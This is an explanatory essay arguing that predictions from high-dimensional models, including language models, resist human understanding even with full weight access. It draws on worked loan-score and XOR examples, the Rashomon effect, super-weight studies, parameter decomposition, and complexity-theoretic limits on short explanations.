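# Why predictions from high-dimensional models resist human understanding, even with full access to the weights

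## What the claim says and what understanding a prediction means

A predictive model is a rule that turns data about a case into a number, such as the chance that a borrower repays or that a particular word comes next in a sentence. Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use such models, and the large language models behind chatbots are predictive models too. Critics who find them opaque usually ask for disclosure, meaning that the owner should publish the model or give it to a regulator. Disclosure may not be enough, because when a model combines hundreds or thousands of quantities that affect one another, someone could have the whole model and still not understand a single prediction. Leslie (2019) raised this concern in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, the Alan Turing Institute's official guide for the British public sector, warning that many models rely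 on high-dimensional correlations (patterns across a great many variables at once) that human-scale reasoning cannot interpret.

### A loan score on paper

Suppose a bank scores applicants on three facts: annual income in thousands of pounds, missed payments in the past two years, and years at the current address. Its rule is

score = 2 × income − 15 × missed payments + 3 × years at address

and it lends to anyone who reaches 90. An applicant who earns £30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for five years scores 60 − 15 + 15 = 60. The bank refuses her.

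Income, missed payments and years at address are the *input variables*, the data given to the model, often called features. The numbers 2, −15 and 3 are *weights*, also called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the scores fit past cases. The model then uses the same weights for every new applicant.

Anyone who can multiply can answer any question the applicant asks. Another £15,000 of income would bring her score to exactly 90. A clean payment record alone would have left it at 75, which is still too low. The bank can also promise all its customers, without checking their files, that another missed payment will never raise their score, because the weight on missed payments is negative.

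Now the bank adds one term, 1 × missed payments × years at address, because it thinks borrowers who have lived at one address for a long time usually catch up after missing a payment. This term is an *interaction*, which means the effect of one quantity on the output depends on the value of another. At five years' residence, a missed payment now lowers the score by 10 points instead of 15. At twenty years, it raises the score by 5. The bank's promise is now false, but nobody could tell that from the −15 alone.

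A careful person can check the three pairs that three variables form, but 500 variables form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million triples. Models of this size are realistic. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021), an economic study of how to regulate lenders' algorithms, uses a credit model with more than 500 variables. At five seconds a term, a person would need about 42 minutes to add up 500 separate variables for one applicant, and about 174 hours if every pair counted too.

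A neural network computes further quantities between the data and the output. Its units, called *neurons*, each compute one number from their inputs and pass it on, usually to many other neurons. During training, the network may come to represent concepts or patterns that nobody gave it, called *internal features*. A lending network, for example, might form something like "moved house after a separation" from address and account data. Internal features have no labels, and researchers have to find out whether each one sits in one neuron or in many. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, a philosophical paper on what the powerful owe to the people they govern, Lazar (2022) writes that the largest models represent billions and sometimes trillions of relations. Reading a billion weights at five seconds each would take 158 years. Lazar adds that the outputs of such models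 often lack the regularities that make a formula easy to follow, since they can jump or change direction as an input changes smoothly.

### What disclosure removes

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state withholds how its system works. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or mathematics. The third is a mismatch between the high-dimensional mathematical optimisation that sets a model's weights and the scale and style of human reasoning.

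Disclosure removes secrecy. The most complete disclosure gives the recipient *full access to the weights*, which means having the whole model file and being able to read it, run it on any input and alter it (many papers call this white-box access). Disclosure doesn't supply the skill to understand the file, but a regulator can hire people who have that skill. The mismatch remains even then, because an expert who opens the bank's file faces the same 124,750 products as a layperson.

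Rudin (2018) makes a similar distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defining a black box as a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. Models are often both. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, belongs to a private firm and needs more than 130 factors. Publishing the model would end the secrecy, but it would still need all those factors.

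According to Lazar, OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 had both problems too. The company disclosed neither the training data nor the number of parameters. It did publish a technical paper of about 100 pages and a 60-page account of risks, from which readers learn, in part, how many sources a given behaviour might have: the data, the initial training, either of two later rounds of training, or the filters and other software around the model. Full access to the weights would not cover all of these, since the weights do not include the surrounding software.

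In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the legal duty to explain an automated decision, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the firm should give her, among other things, the formula and the value it had assigned her on each factor. European law now treats secrecy and unintelligibility as separate problems with different remedies. The Court of Justice ruled that a firm that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or authority, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling concerns what a firm owes a lay customer,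 so it is not evidence about what a trained examiner could do with the same formula.

### Three meanings of transparency

"Transparent" is itself a loose word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, split it into properties that a model can have separately.

*Simulatability* is the strictest. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. The three-variable score easily qualifies. Lipton argues that a model's form does not guarantee simulatability. People often call linear models (weighted sums, like the original loan score) interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable, yet a linear model with enough variables is not simulatable either, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very long list of rules. He grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks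 human cognition is limited enough to confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. People could disagree about whether 42 minutes is reasonable, but not about whether 158 years is.

Decision trees, which sort cases by a chain of yes-or-no questions, show that simulatability is ambiguous. A balanced tree with a million end points needs only twenty questions for any one case, so a clerk can follow one applicant down it in a minute without understanding the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

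*Decomposability* takes less sustained effort from the reader. It means that each input, weight and calculation in the model has an intuitive meaning of its own, as −15 does when it represents the effect of a missed payment. Lipton warns against trusting such readings too far. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the data also include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

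*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks, and having the finished weights does not provide one.

These distinctions separate two difficulties that "high-dimensional" can refer to, the number of variables and the interactions between them. A purely additive score with 500 variables is tedious to simulate, but a supervisor can still inspect the weights one at a time. If the weight on missed payments is negative, a missed payment lowers every score, other things equal. Interactions are the more serious difficulty because they prevent the supervisor from examining each variable separately.

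### Four things a person may want

Lazar defines explaining as giving an audience what it needs for a justified understanding, and he notes that what it needs depends on its goals and capacities. An explanation that satisfies an expert may be incomprehensible to anyone else. People who want to understand a prediction may want any of four things, and a model can provide some of them without the others.

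People who want to understand a model may want to predict its output. Full access to the weights lets them do this in one sense, since they can run the model. But running it yields one answer at a time and no expectation to check the answer against. Rudin shows why that matters. Clerks type the COMPAS factors into a survey, and if they err on 1% of entries, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one mistake. Such mistakes have sometimes determined bail decisions. To notice one, a judge would need a rough idea of what the score should be.

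People who want to know why a model produced a particular output are usually given a *simple explanation*, a short description of the model's behaviour that leaves some of it out, such as a list of the most influential input variables. Rudin objects that such a description can reproduce most of a model's outputs and still misreport how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history, but she does not claim to know because the tool is secret. Her example shows that matching a model's outputs is not enough to establish why the model produced them.

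People may want to know what would change a model's output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling them. In their example, an applicant learns that the lender refused her on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted her on £45,000. This statement describes how the decision depends on external facts without describing the model's internal logic, so it can be found by running the model on altered data, without reading the weights. It is true of the original loan score above, but it would also be true of a score that considered only whether income reached £45,000, so it conveys little about the mechanism. Several such statements can also be true at once. For example, ten more years at the same address would also have brought the applicant to 90. Wachter and colleagues recognise this and recommend giving people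 a varied set of these statements, chosen with regard to what they can change.

Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's data protection regulation contained no binding right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has since found one in it. But the Court also suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, which is close to what they had recommended.

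Finally, people may want to be sure that the model never penalises one group for its race, or never rewards a missed payment. This is a claim about all possible inputs, and there are too many to test, since five hundred yes-or-no variables allow about 3 × 10^150 different applicants. Good average performance does not help much either. Lipton notes that the standard accuracy measures offer little assurance against discrimination, and he retells a medical case in which a model gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real in the data, presumably because hospitals had treated asthmatics more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern, but a test on more records from the same hospitals would have counted the prediction as correct.

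Wachter and colleagues list three aims for the person affected by a decision: to understand it, to have grounds to contest it, and to learn what to change. A regulator tends to need the reasons and the guarantees more. A counterfactual statement can therefore serve a refused applicant well but be of almost no use to a regulator.

### The argument in steps

With the terms fixed, the argument runs as follows.

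1. The predictions of these models depend on many quantities that interact.
2. A person can hold only a few quantities in mind at once.
3. Any account of the model that is short enough for a person to take in leaves out some of its behaviour.
4. So possession of the weights does not by itself give a person an understanding of the predictions.
5. So a supervisor who receives the weights remains at a disadvantage to whoever built the model.

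The evidence for premise 1 comes from analyzing what a weight can mean when other quantities vary, and from dissecting real neural networks. Rudin challenges the premise by asking whether the complexity was ever necessary. A model of three rules, which use only a person's age and number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does with its 130-odd factors. She reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on orderly data with meaningful variables. If she is right, many courts and lenders could avoid the problem by choosing a different model. This is a strong reply for such cases, which were the subject of much of the early debate. It does not apply to language models, because nobody has a three-rule substitute for them. It also does not explain predictions already made. Two models can be equally accurate overall and disagree about particular people,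 so a defendant whom COMPAS has scored learns nothing about her score from the three rules.

Experiments with people test premise 2, and Rudin cites the familiar estimate that a person can hold seven items in mind at once, give or take two. The premise alone proves little. Nobody can hold a whole tax code in mind either, but accountants can work with one because they take it a part at a time and write things down. The limit on memory matters only if the model can't be divided into parts that make sense separately. Premise 2 therefore depends on the interactions in premise 1, and a researcher who broke a network into readable parts would weaken the argument even though the limit on memory would remain.

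Premise 3 has to be settled by mathematical proof. Rudin argues informally that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so the original could be thrown away. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its reader may not know which cases those are. Her argument has a gap, which she partly acknowledges, because some large models may be needlessly large and so have a short, exact equivalent. The premise therefore holds for models that nobody can compress without loss, and it is an open question how many real models are like that. Even when a summary must omit something, the omission may not affect what the reader wanted to know.

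Step 4 can be tested directly by giving outsiders a complete model and asking them to discover things about it. Anyone with the file can obtain outputs and usually a counterfactual for one applicant. If the argument is right, outsiders should find it harder to obtain reasons for the model's predictions or guarantees about its behavior.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4 without a further premise, that the model's builder knows relevant things about it that the weights do not show. The *builder* here is whoever trains the model and chooses its form, and the *supervisor* is whoever must oversee it from outside, such as a regulator, an auditor, a client or a manager. If nobody can read the weights, the builder cannot read them either, and Lazar remarks that the process by which training arrives at such models is inscrutable even to the most advanced researchers. Equal ignorance is a serious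 problem, but it is not an *informational asymmetry*, a difference between what the builder knows about the model and what the supervisor can know. Blattner and colleagues assume such an asymmetry. Their lender learns from the training data and picks the model, while their regulator sees only a linear summary in a few key variables, which misses some of the model's behaviour. They justify this restriction by the sheer number of parameters, or by the owner's wish to protect a proprietary algorithm. Their results show what a regulator should do under that restriction. Whether a regulator who holds the full weights is still limited in this way is a separate, factual question.

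## Why a single weight says little about a prediction

Anyone can read the −15 on missed payments in the bank's first loan score. Reading weights one at a time like this works for a weighted sum whose input variables vary independently. A regulator who opens a model file will probably start the same way, but in most other models this is misleading, as very small examples can show.

### Two records of one income

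Suppose the bank records each applicant's income twice, in thousands of pounds. The figure on the application form is x1 and the figure on the tax return is x2, and for nearly everybody they are almost equal. Training produces this rule:

score = 3 × x1 − 2 × x2

The bank's rule gives higher scores to people who earn more, even though its weight on tax-return income is −2. An applicant with 30 on both documents scores 90 − 60 = 30, and an applicant with 40 on both scores 120 − 80 = 40. The rule "score = x2" also gives them 30 and 40, but its weight on tax-return income is +1. A reader who looks only at the −2 will wrongly conclude that the bank penalises people for the income on their tax returns.

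Statisticians call variables that move together in this way *collinear*. When x1 equals x2, only the sum of the two weights affects the score, so weights of 100 and −99 would give the same score as 3 and −2. The training data therefore determine the sum, but how it is split between the two weights may depend on a few unusual applicants or a setting in the training software.

The −2 means that if x2 rises by one and x1 stays the same, the score falls by 2. Few applicants differ from one another in that way, but for those who do, it can matter a lot. For example, a self-employed applicant with 30 on the form and 40 on the tax return scores 10 under the trained rule and 40 under the other. A supervisor needs the bank's data to know how common such applicants are, because the two weights don't show how closely x1 and x2 agree.

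### An exclusive-or network

Interactions make a single weight hard to interpret even when the input variables are independent. Neural networks create interactions by applying a simple nonlinear function to each neuron's weighted sum. Without such a function, a stack of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum. A common choice is *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so a neuron can stay at zero until its inputs pass a threshold.

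Suppose the bank asks two credit agencies whether an applicant lives at the address she gave. If the first agency confirms the address, x1 is 1, and otherwise it is 0; x2 does the same for the second agency. The bank wants a warning whenever the agencies disagree. Logicians call this function *exclusive-or*: the output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A network with two neurons, A and B, can compute it:

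A = ReLU(x1 + x2)

B = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = A − 2 × B

| x1 | x2 | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first agency's confirmation (x1) raises y from 0 to 1 if the second agency has not confirmed, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the second agency has. All four input weights are +1, which suggests instead that a confirmation from either agency raises the output. Averaged over the four cases, the effect of x1 is zero, so an analyst who measured only the average would conclude that x1 is irrelevant.

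Changing only the −2 to −1 makes the network compute ordinary "or", with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1, so a confirmation never lowers the output. The weights on x1 are the same in both networks, and the weight that differs is in another layer. Someone who saw only the −2 could tell that B lowers the output, but not what makes B rise.

Anyone who considers all the numbers together can still understand this network in about a minute. When the inputs are 0 or 1, B equals x1 × x2, so y = x1 + x2 − 2 × x1 × x2, a formula with one interaction term like the one the bank added to its loan score. Larger models are harder to understand because they might contain so many of these terms. 500 variables form 124,750 pairs and 500 × 499 × 498 ÷ 6 = 20,708,500 triples. At five seconds each, reading the triples alone would take more than three years without a break, and there are also about 2.6 billion groups of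 four.

A network doesn't need a separate weight for each possible interaction among its inputs. A single ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 on each of 500 yes-or-no variables and a bias of -499 outputs 1 if every answer is yes and 0 otherwise. That is an interaction among all 500 variables, and it takes only 501 numbers. Most possible interactions are presumably absent or negligible in any given model, but the weight file doesn't list the ones that are present.

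### Many sets of weights, one set of outputs

The exclusive-or network would give the same outputs if A and B swapped places, provided each neuron kept its own incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of h neurons can be arranged in h! orders (h × (h − 1) × … × 1) without changing the network's outputs. For ten neurons, there are 3,628,800 equivalent networks. A weight's position in the file therefore has no meaning of its own, and an auditor who learned what the fourth neuron does in one network could not assume that the fourth neuron does the same in another.

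A weight's size is partly arbitrary too. Multiply everything that goes into B by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

B = ReLU(10 × x1 + 10 × x2 − 10)

y = A − 0.2 × B

In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every output the same, because ReLU of ten times a number is ten times ReLU of that number. Any other positive factor would also work, so a weight of −2 could have been −0.0002 in a network that makes the same predictions. Ranking weights by size to find the important ones therefore partly reflects accidents of training.

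An analyst can partly get around these symmetries by comparing products of weights instead of reading each weight on its own. Rescaling B does not change the sign of its effect or the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, which is −2 in both versions.

### Equally good models with different reasons

Reordered and rescaled networks agree on every input. Models that disagree on some inputs can also fit the data about equally well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition, that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) formalizes this as the ε-Rashomon set, which contains every model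 whose loss, a measure of its error on the data, is within a relative tolerance ε of the best loss found. If the best loss is 0.200 and ε is 5%, the set includes every model with a loss of up to 0.210. For a population whose two income records agree, the rules "3 × x1 − 2 × x2" and "x2" belong to the same Rashomon set.

Models that perform about equally well can differ in the things a reader of weights looks for. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recounts Breiman's observation that the importance scores of input variables varied from one good model to another. Some models rely heavily on interactions while others perform as well with separate effects alone, according to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025). An interaction in the weights is therefore weak evidence that the data required one. An extreme case is the "Rashomon quartet" in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining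 Interpretable Models* (2025), four models that perform almost identically on an artificial dataset but have very different explanations.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the effect to information lost because a dataset is finite and represents the world imperfectly, which leaves room for several interpretations. Machine-learning researchers call a task *underspecified* when the data and the accuracy target don't determine which model training will produce. The models that fit the data and meet the target behave differently on cases unlike those in the data. The bank's two rules could give the same results for a million past applicants with matching documents, and the self-employed applicant would still get 10 or 40 depending on which rule the bank happened to get.

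The model in use still has definite reasons for its predictions. If the bank applied 3 × x1 − 2 × x2, the self-employed applicant's tax return did lower her score, even though another rule exists. The Rashomon effect undermines the inference from the model to the world, in this case the idea that people with more income on their tax returns are worse borrowers. Breiman worried about this, and imagined two statisticians, each satisfied that a model fits the same data, who reach different conclusions about nature's mechanism.

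The Rashomon effect also weakens a reason as a justification. "Your tax return lowered your score" may be true of the bank's model but false of a dozen others that predict repayment just as well, and the applicant could fairly ask why the bank chose this one. To answer her, a supervisor would have to compare several models. This is possible for some simple kinds of model. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, researchers can now list or represent whole Rashomon sets for decision trees and some weighted-sum models. The same essay argues from the effect that accuracy and simplicity do not conflict where many good models exist. That supports Rudin's advice to look for a simple model first, at least for the kinds of data she had in mind.

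### Weights that matter and weights that explain

Some single weights in language models matter so much that they look like counterexamples to this argument. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight to zero in Llama-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. Its average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70% to 35%. Its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose from about 6 to more than 1,200. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the same uncertainty. When they instead kept that weight and removed 7,000 of the other largest weights, some of them larger, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They called weights like the first one *super weights* and found between one and six in each model they listed.

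Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. The rest of the study shows that the super weight affects predictions generally rather than storing the fact that winters are cold. It produces a huge value in an early layer, and connections that skip over later layers carry that value through the network at the same size and in the same place whatever the prompt. One effect is to lower the probabilities of "the", commas and full stops in general. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the huge value, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the value accounts for only part of the weight's effect.

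The loan score shows how a weight can be indispensable and still explain nothing. Rewrite the original version as

score = c × (2 × income − 15 × missed payments + 3 × years at address)

with c = 1. If somebody sets c to zero, every applicant scores 0 and the bank refuses them all, so no number in the model matters more. But c cannot explain why the bank refused one applicant and accepted another, because it is the same for both. The −15 can, since it accounts for a difference between people who missed a payment and people who did not. A super weight is more like c. An explanation of "cold" has to involve something that would have been different had the prompt been about summer.

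Later work has confirmed that super weights exist, but suggests that they depend more on other weights than they first appeared to. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and all five models collapsed. In the smallest, OLMo-1B, perplexity rose from 13 to nearly 48,000. They also zeroed the two largest candidate weights in each of five other models, with no measurable effect. They take this as a sign that super weights are not universal, but the test can't show that, because they chose these weights by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for spikes in the values that pass through the network. Size is a poor guide for the reason given above. Llama's neurons allow a similar rescaling, so one could make a super weight ten times smaller without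 changing any output.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many subnetworks, may depend less on single weights. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) tested several of these models and found true super weights only in Qwen3-MoE. The sample is small, and Wesel's explanation that the other models' training spreads influence more evenly is untested.

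Other weights can be critical only as a group. Subramanian and colleagues could not break Llama-3.2-3B by removing two large weights, but Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, brought its scores close to zero on most of their tests by masking about 1,500 of its three billion weights. They found those weights by multiplying each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as the weight changes. Masking the same number of weights chosen by size alone, or by gradient alone, did far less damage. Rescaling may be part of the explanation. If a neuron's outgoing weight shrinks tenfold while its incoming weights grow tenfold, the gradient of the outgoing weight grows tenfold and the product stays the same. Datta and colleagues think that trained models work because the scales of many weights balance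 one another, which would mean that a weight's importance depends on its relation to the others.

The best-studied super weights fit that pattern. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces one in Llama-2. Neuron 7890 in an early layer takes a huge value only at the first token (a word or part of a word) of a text, because its incoming weights line up with that token's internal pattern. Its outgoing weights then carry the value to a few positions, including position 2533. Yu and colleagues list the weight that connects neuron 7890 to position 2533 as the super weight of Llama-2-7B. Someone who found only that weight would learn that it is critical, but would need the neuron's thousands of incoming weights to learn when it matters.

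In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) concluded that the huge values work like extra constants, because they hardly vary even though the network recomputes them for each text. The researchers could suppress these values by changing how the network rescales its values between layers, without making the model worse at predicting text. Some super weights may therefore be by-products of a design choice, from which a supervisor would learn little about language.

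Super weights may be poor targets for changing a model's behaviour. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the weights at the top of their ranking, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and left the rest of OLMo-1B fixed. Accuracy on a set of four-option science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, the rate for guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers, accuracy rose to 64%, though they ran that comparison only once.

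### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

There may be better units for understanding a network than single weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how neural networks compute their outputs. It reports that networks do not divide naturally into neurons or layers either, partly because of superposition (the hypothesis that a network spreads each internal feature over several neurons). It adds that researchers have mostly studied the values that flow through a network and have paid little attention to how the weights produce them. *Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to work on the weights directly, by finding simpler pieces that add up to the whole set of weights. Each piece may involve many weights and share them with many other pieces.

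The exclusive-or network gives a rough idea of such a piece. Its four input weights form a two-by-two grid of ones:

1 1

1 1

No single entry in the grid means much, but the grid as a whole simply adds the two inputs and sends the total to both neurons. Mathematicians call a grid like this *rank-one* because multiplying each entry of one list by each entry of another produces it. A rank-one grid responds to a single pattern in the incoming values and produces a single pattern in the outgoing ones.

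In January 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, whereas older work had assumed that the raw weights were the natural units. The method needed a lot of memory because each piece was as large as the entire network. Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* proposed a less demanding version. Both studies dealt mainly with toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. A 2026 successor, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights, leaving out only the tables that convert words to numbers and back.

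Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet several requirements. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each must be simple, and the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input. Most importantly, one must be able to remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. If one only had to be able to remove them all at once, meaningless pieces could easily meet the requirement. For example, two pieces with equal and opposite effects would both count as unneeded. One could also invent a separate piece for every sentence in the training data and reproduce every output perfectly, yet learn nothing about how the network works. The training therefore searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most and adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

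The trained decomposition has about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each token. Many have a recognisable role. One pair detects the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is", and others help close brackets or choose between "his" and "her". The researchers edited one piece by hand and changed the model's predictions of emoticons as they intended. This is better evidence of the piece's role than a plausible label, because they predicted the edit's effect from their account of the piece.

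The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. Removing the supposedly unneeded pieces can also do damage. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the output had changed moderately, and after 320 steps it had little in common with the original. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition must survive every such attack, but they say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

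Scale is a further limit. Llama-7B has about a hundred times as many weights, and even the small model uses its pieces around 4,000 times in processing a sentence of twenty tokens. The researchers traced only a few behaviours by hand and expect to need automation for the rest. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found that AI systems can already read some small networks from their weights but cannot yet patch language models. The researchers' diagrams show which pieces influence which others, but not yet how those influences combine where the network applies a nonlinear function to its totals. In the exclusive-or network, such a diagram would show the piece that adds the inputs but not the step that turns the total into a warning.

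## What has been proved about short explanations of large models

The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues reproduces its language model only roughly, and a later method may come closer. Premise 3 of the argument is that no method can fully succeed, because any account short enough for a person to understand leaves out some of the model's behaviour. Several researchers have tried to prove such limits. They first needed a measure of how short a description can be.

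### The shortest program

The usual measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. A million repetitions of "01" fill two million characters but have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no short program. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits (bits) but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs more than ten bits shorter than those strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The choice of programming language hardly matters, because adding a translator of fixed length lets a program written in one language run in another.

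A model is as complex as the function it computes, regardless of the size of its weight file. The single neuron in the last section had 501 numbers, but "1 if all 500 answers are yes, otherwise 0" describes it completely. Reordering or rescaling neurons can change the weights without changing the function, and so leaves the complexity the same. The combined length of the weight file and the code that runs it is an upper limit on the complexity. There is no general way to calculate the exact value, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Finding a short program for the function proves that its complexity is low, but a short program may exist even if nobody has found it.

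### A simpler explanation must err somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao proves that if the explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two give different outputs on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for the explanation would also compute the model, and the model could not be more complex than the explanation.

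The proof follows entirely from the definition of complexity. The theorem is an exact form of Rudin's remark that an explanation which matched the model everywhere would be the model. It also fixes a gap in her version, because a needlessly large model has low complexity. But applying the theorem to a particular language model requires knowing that the model's complexity exceeds what a person can read, and nobody can compute that.

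The theorem also does not establish how often the explanation is wrong. Suppose a lender's model takes 500 yes-or-no answers and refuses everyone who has missed a payment, except for a million combinations of answers that follow no pattern. Writing down the exceptions takes nearly 500 million bits. The rule "refuse everyone who has missed a payment" is therefore far simpler than the model and, as the theorem requires, sometimes wrong. But there are about 3 × 10^150 possible combinations, so the rule is wrong for roughly one in 3 × 10^144 of them. An honest applicant will almost certainly never match an exception, though a fraudster with the list could match one on purpose.

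Some of the stronger conclusions Rao draws from the theorem don't hold up. One is that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. In the proof, the lower bound on the largest error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a yes-or-no model, this guarantees at least one wrong answer. For a model that outputs a number, that difference can be arbitrarily small, so the bound allows an explanation whose error is always negligible. Rao adds that the error becomes serious as the gap in complexity grows, but the bound does not depend on that gap.

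Rao therefore suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output, may be contradictory for complex models. The article would be contradictory if it demanded that an explanation match the model exactly. The proof does support Rao's advice that a rule should state how much error an explanation may contain, and on which inputs.

A lower limit on average error would worry supervisors more. Rao's calculation supports one for random yes-or-no functions, which have no pattern. With high probability, any explanation up to about 18% of the length of the full list of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list, which is false. An explanation that copies three quarters of the list and gives the more common answer for the rest is about a quarter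 shorter than the list, but is wrong on at most one input in eight. In any case, a model whose outputs had no pattern would be useless for predicting new cases.

Rao analyzes the effect of high dimension using smooth models, whose output can't change faster than some fixed rate. One can explain a smooth model with a table, by dividing the possible inputs into small boxes and recording one output for each. If every input variable lies between 0 and 1, the maximum rate is 1 and the tolerated error is 0.1, then a model with three variables needs 9^3 = 729 boxes and one with ten needs 16^10, about a trillion. Other kinds of explanation can be much shorter. A weighted sum of 500 variables is also smooth, and its formula fits on a few pages. Rao also states that every explanation of limited length has some minimum error for any smooth model. The weighted sum's formula is short and has no error,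 so the claim can hold only for the hardest smooth models.

Two other results, both from Rao, are more encouraging. According to Rao, the size of the table depends on the data that actually occur, so if records with 1,000 variables lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is ten instead of 1,000. Such a table could be badly wrong about a case off that surface, like the self-employed applicant whose two income records disagree. Rao also argues that explanations of a model's behaviour near one input can be very short. The proof works only for a neighbourhood so small that the output barely changes within it, so an explanation would only have to say that nearby inputs get about the same output.

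### Complete explanations of language models

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider models that output probabilities, as language models do. They define a *completely faithful explanation* as a text from which a fixed program can recover the probability of every possible output, to any precision. For a question x, let e be the length in bits of such an explanation of what the model does with x. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to the answer y, and C(y|x) the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. Their theorem is that, up to a fixed constant,

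−log₂ Q(y|x) + e + 2 log₂(e + 1) ≥ C(y|x)

The first term is small when the model gives the answer a high probability. The same inequality holds on average over any mixture of questions and correct answers.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the answer. A program can rebuild the model's probabilities from the explanation and then assign short codes to likely answers. An answer with probability 1/1,024 gets a code of about ten bits. The explanation followed by the code is enough to print the answer, so together they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that prints it. The logarithmic term is the number of bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. If the correct answer is 1,000 bits long and has no shorter description, and the model gives it probability 1/1,024, the explanation needs about 970 bits, plus or minus the constant.

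Suzuki and Wang call the result a quadrilemma. A complex environment, a model that performs well in it, a short explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together. They think most applications need the first three, so people who design AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

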